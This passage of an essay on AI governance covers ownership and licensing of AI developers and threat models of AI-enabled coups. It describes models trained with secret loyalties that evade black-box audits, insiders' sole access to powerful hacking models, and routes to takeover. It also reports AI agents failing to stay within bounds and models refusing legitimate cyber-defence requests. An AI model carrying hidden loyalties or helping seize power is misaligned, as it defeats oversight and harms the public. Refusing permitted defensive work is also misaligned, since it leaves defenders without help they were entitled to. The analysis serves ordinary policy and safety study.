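A 1% stake can give the Chinese state a board seat that ordinary investors could not buy at Anthropic. Officials do not always need such a stake to intervene. In November 2020 they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized financial regulators. Ma later gave up control of Ant.

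These channels make Chinese developers answerable to somebody outside the company, which critics of Anthropic and OpenAI often ask for, but not to the people at risk. A Chinese hospital could benefit if officials decided to hold back a dangerous model, but it could not make them explain a decision to release one. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell how often officials use their influence, since neither the party nor the companies publish the party's instructions.

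### Ownership, licenses and public corporations

A government that wanted more control over AI could buy shares in developers, license them or charter a new organization. These options fall between a fully private company and a federal department, and they would help outsiders to very different degrees.

A government can buy shares in a company without giving the public any more influence over it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Taxpayers could make money from the stake, but the government got no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The "golden share" it obtained in U.S. Steel that year gives it more power, since the president can veto the closure or relocation of some plants. A similar share in OpenAI could let a president block a release. Outsiders would still depend on the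 judgment of the president, who might use the veto to help the Pentagon get fewer limits on a model.

Full public ownership would make a developer subject to the Constitution, freedom of information law and Congress's control of its budget. It would also put the people who build the models and the people who want to use them in war under the same president, leaving no independent supplier who could refuse.

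Licensing leaves a company private but requires it to get a regulator's permission. How much this helps outsiders depends on who may take part in the decision. For nuclear reactors, the Atomic Energy Act entitles "any person whose interest may be affected" to request a hearing, and people who live within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor usually qualify. They must raise a specific objection that the regulator's judges consider worth hearing, and if they lose, they can go to court. The same right would let a hospital challenge an AI model capable of hacking before its release, which no U.S. hospital can do today.

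Reactor licensing is difficult to apply to AI because a model that can attack any computer could affect billions of people, far more than live near a reactor. Congress could reserve the right to object for groups such as hospitals, banks and water utilities, whose systems a model has been shown to threaten. Hearings on reactors have also sometimes lasted years, by which time an AI model would be obsolete. A short deadline for objections would partly solve this, but it would exclude people who cannot read a technical report quickly. Large developers can afford lawyers better than small ones can, so licensing could protect them from competition.

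Congress can also create a corporation by law, and that corporation can still be bound by the Constitution even if it is called private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak, the passenger railroad, for rejecting his political billboard. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for purposes of the First Amendment, because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. OpenAI and Anthropic would not meet that test, since no government appoints their boards.

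An AI developer organized like the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company that Congress founded in 1933, would give outsiders more ways to hold it accountable than any of the other forms. The president nominates the authority's nine directors and the Senate confirms them. Anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and people it injures can often sue it as they would a private company. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court let a man sue after his boat hit a power line that the authority's workers were raising from a river. The Court held that the authority was not immune merely because its work involved discretion. A hospital harmed by such a developer's model would have a better chance of compensation than one harmed by a federal department's model.

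It would still have no vote on the corporation's board, and politicians could still interfere with the board. In 2025 Trump dismissed so many of the authority's directors that it could not make major decisions for months. Congress could guard against this by giving directors fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for misconduct, if the courts allowed it. It could also reserve a few seats for nominees of the groups most at risk.

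## Could control of an AI developer become power over others?

Some researchers think the group that controls an AI developer could one day have far more power than the owners of an ordinary company, because AI might do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and the developer decides whose instructions its AI follows. Small groups control many other companies without threatening any government. A family that owns a brewery, for example, can pollute a river or cheat its customers, but it can't use its product to resist the police.

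Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought. They argue that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Those people might run a developer, a government or an army. The argument concerns AI that is better than people at most of the relevant work, and no developer has publicly shown such a system.

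### Three routes to a takeover

People who try to seize power usually need a lot of help. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet leaders declared themselves in charge and planned an assault on the Russian parliament. Commanders of elite units refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed within three days. Capable AI could remove the need for this help. If AI systems did most of a country's military and administrative work and always obeyed its leader, few people would be in a position to refuse to help.

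The same could happen inside a developer. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 after more than 700 employees threatened to leave, but a company whose AI models did its research could ignore such a threat.

A developer's leaders could also train a model with a secret loyalty to them. It would behave normally for customers and pass their tests, then favor the leaders' interests when it mattered. The danger would be greatest if a government or army relied on the model. Since developers use models to help build later ones, the loyalty might spread to those too.

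The third route is sole access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning or weapons design. A few insiders could use such a model to gain influence before others could respond. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system. Without oversight, they could gradually start using it for their own purposes. Developers have to tell the public very little about internal deployment, which is when this would happen.

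Control of an AI developer could become power over others without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading company could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on an enormous scale, or by shaping regulation while it still had influence. Very fast economic growth could also concentrate the world's wealth among a smaller fraction of people. Most of this could be legal, so courts and police might have no reason to intervene.

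### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

OpenAI's founders argued about this danger long before ChatGPT. In November 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. OpenAI (2024) published that email, along with many from 2017, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit.

By the summer of 2017 the founders had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise money, and they began to negotiate over who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to a message from his go-between, Shivon Zilis, to hold 50% to 60% of the shares.

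In September Musk proposed a board on which investors in the first funding round, mostly himself, would appoint four directors and holders of common shares would elect three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. At 16, he would have a quarter of the votes. But each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk could have kept his majority by having any two of his four appointees vote against newcomers.

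On 20 September, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. They thought it unwise to set up the company so that he could make himself a dictator, when other structures would avoid that possibility.

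Musk had apparently argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company close to building AGI would matter much more than any individual. The events of 2023 partly support both sides, because the threat to leave worked, but most of the staff had to join in making it.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman said they did not understand why Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had led them to neglect the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying and keeping it a nonprofit. He left the board the following February.

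OpenAI, a party to the dispute, selected these emails and redacted parts of some. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes the central passage from emails revealed in the court case, so that passage is not in doubt. But the founders' motives were mixed, because Musk's plan threatened their own influence as well as the world's safety. In notes that OpenAI published later, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company.

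The emails show that OpenAI's founders saw the allocation of board seats as a decision about power over other people, years before outsiders had any reason to pay attention to it. Their fear does not show that anyone could have ruled through AI. In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 employees, and its best-known system played a video game. Musk now controls a different developer, xAI, through SpaceX.

### Who gets the most capable hacking models?

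Anthropic and OpenAI both limited access to their most capable hacking models in 2026, so their choices show how a company handles an ability that few others have. In April, Anthropic gave selected organizations a preview of its Mythos model through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose later members. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) describe OpenAI's limits on its Astra model.

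| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the recipients? | Anthropic, which worked with the US government and others before it expanded the program | OpenAI |
| Who were they? | 11 named partners and over 40 other organizations in April, then about 150 more in June | A small group of testers that included the US government; OpenAI declined to name the organizations |
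| What were the criteria? | Responsibility for critical software, the damage an attack on it could do and, for the June group, Anthropic's security requirements | Responsibility for critical infrastructure, or membership in OpenAI's trusted access program |
| What was the safety reason? | Defenders needed time to fix flaws, and no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release | Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step |

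The safety case for restricting Mythos was strong. Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months, and an attacker with access to it could have found many of the same flaws. Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the limits, but the company's managers ran the program.

Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. A 200-bed hospital would probably not qualify by that measure, but the company that makes its software might. The June group did include healthcare organizations. Neither company mentioned an appeal for rejected applicants in its announcement.

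The named partners included Amazon and Google, which own shares in Anthropic. This does not prove favoritism, because billions of people depend on those companies' software and any sensible list would have included them. But Anthropic was deciding which companies would get the best defensive tool available, and some candidates were its own investors. OpenAI had a commercial interest too, because according to Forlini it sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. Without a list of its testers, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI favored good customers.

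The restrictions also hurt some of the people they were supposed to protect. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting frequent refusals.

Both companies have since given more people access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the company has given access to NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine uses OpenAI's tools to protect civilian infrastructure. Although the technology is now less exclusive, a private company in San Francisco decides which governments get it.

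Anthropic now offers one model with two sets of safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. The public gets Fable 5.1, which declines risky requests about hacking and biology or passes them to another model, while approved organizations get the less restricted Mythos 5.1. The main difference in what the two groups can do is therefore a setting that Anthropic controls.

### Could rivals, states, leaks or suppliers stop a takeover?

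Davidson and colleagues' argument requires more than an unusually powerful company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe or permanent loss of power will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

Rival developers could help the intended victims of a takeover defend themselves. A lead of a few months over those rivals would not give a developer long to take over a country. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI designated Astra as critical in September, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

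A short lead could become more valuable if progress sped up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a group that is ahead of everybody else on the same growth curve. Suppose two developers each double their capabilities every year, and one is a year ahead. The leader will always be twice as capable. But suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that doublings finish after 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months. If one developer starts six months early, it will have doubled twice by the time its rival has doubled once. Four and a half months later, it will have doubled four times and its rival less than twice, so the leader will be more than four times as capable.

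Nobody has shown that AI progress follows the second pattern. METR's uncertain estimate of a speedup at Anthropic is consistent with some acceleration, but it covers only one company. Rivals can also copy published ideas or hire the leader's staff, which would narrow the gap.

Governments have a more direct check because they have police and armies. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. This is strong evidence that, for now, the US government can overrule a leading developer within hours.

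The order also shows why state force is an imperfect safeguard. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company believed was a minor way around Fable's safeguards. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. For a time, the government's intervention reduced the number of people with access to the models. As Anthropic described it, the order did not cover American employees, who could apparently keep using the models inside the company.

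State force can't prevent a takeover if the people attempting it run the state. Davidson and colleagues worry about presidents and generals as well as executives. A government that can commandeer a model can also use it to take over, and can hide its actions more easily than a company can.

Leaks make any conspiracy riskier. Employees and outside researchers have already exposed things OpenAI had not disclosed, including its exit agreements and its agents' posts on a German wiki. A plan that depended on hundreds of engineers would probably not stay secret. But training a secret loyalty into a model might require only a few people to know about it, and fewer as AI took over more of the training work.

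*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested whether auditors could find such a loyalty without a leak. The researchers trained models of three sizes to secretly favor a particular person or organization. They then tried several ways of detecting the loyalty from the outside, giving auditors five levels of access and information. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model favored, but they still missed most cases. Checking the training data worked much better and reliably identified the samples that had created the loyalty. The experiment suggests that customers could not rule out a secret loyalty by questioning a model, though it is no evidence that any developer has built one into a product.

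Developers also depend on other companies for chips, data centers and electricity. In July 2017 Sutskever thought AGI could "be built with less than $10B in hardware". Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, 80 times that amount. A developer that needs so much equipment can't hide it, and a supplier or government could cut off the developer's supply. If a company openly defied the state, this dependence would probably be a better check on it than secrecy laws or board seats.

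Cutting off a developer's computing power would work less well against a slow or hidden takeover. Suppliers have little reason to cut off a customer that pays on time, and some may have invested in it. SpaceX and Google also own many of the data centers they use. Replacing an army's staff would take a great deal of computing power, but a few insiders with a better hacking model would need much less.

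Finally, the AI might not obey. Developers struggled throughout 2026 to keep their agents within bounds. Someone who replaced people with AI would have few people left to check it, so a person's failed attempt to seize power might leave the AI in control. That risk should alarm a sensible plotter, but it would not protect the public if the plotter went ahead anyway.

### Which parts have happened?

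| Step in the argument | What people have observed | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the people whose help a leader needs | Developers use AI agents for everyday programming and research | AI could replace most of an army or civil service, and would obey illegal orders |
| A model is secretly loyal to a few people | Researchers have built test models like this, and most outside audits missed the loyalty | A developer could do the same to a widely used product without anyone noticing |
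| A small group has sole access to a strong capability | Anthropic and OpenAI had powerful hacking models before most others, and chose who could use them | A developer could gain a large enough lead to defeat a state |
| The group's power becomes permanent | Founders can keep control of a company indefinitely | Rivals, governments and suppliers would all fail to stop them |

The third step is the best supported, but so far the companies have done nearly the opposite of seizing power. They used their restricted models to help others repair software, and widened access over time. However, the argument is about what a less scrupulous group could do in the same position, and whoever controls either company later would not be bound by its current restraint.

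### Safeguards and what they would cost

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write rules forbidding their models to help anyone seize power, including the developers' own leaders. Such rules would restore some of the refusals that made the 1991 coup fail. But a model might mistake a lawful military operation for a coup. The judges who ruled for the Pentagon against Anthropic had a similar worry. Insiders could also retrain a model to stop following the rules, so someone else would have to check that it still followed them.

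They also want audits for secret loyalties. The 2026 experiment suggests that auditors should see the training data, which is some of a developer's most valuable information. The questions METR and OpenAI agreed on did not cover searching this data. Giving auditors access would risk leaks to competitors, and examining the data would take a lot of time and computing power.

Governments could buy AI for critical systems from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not spread through a whole army. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies are a start. Using several suppliers costs more, and each new system gives attackers another target. The protection is also weaker if the government excludes suppliers that insist on limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

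Sharing the strongest models with several institutions may be the riskiest proposal, because wider access can put dangerous abilities in the wrong hands. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests that testers had designed to get around its safeguards. If ten such requests succeeded or failed independently at that rate, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defenses, but the figure shows why OpenAI hesitated to give everybody the full model.

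Restricting access to one model does not stop attackers from using others. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that the limits disadvantage them against criminals who use openly available models with the safeguards removed. As openly available models improve, the safety reason for restricting an older model will weaken, and a company that keeps the restriction will need another justification.

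A developer could share a model with a few institutions that are independent of one another without releasing it publicly. For example, a legislature's technical staff could get the same access as the developer's executives, so that someone outside both the company and the executive branch would know what the model could do. Each institution would need tight security and expert staff, and each would be another place from which someone could steal the model.
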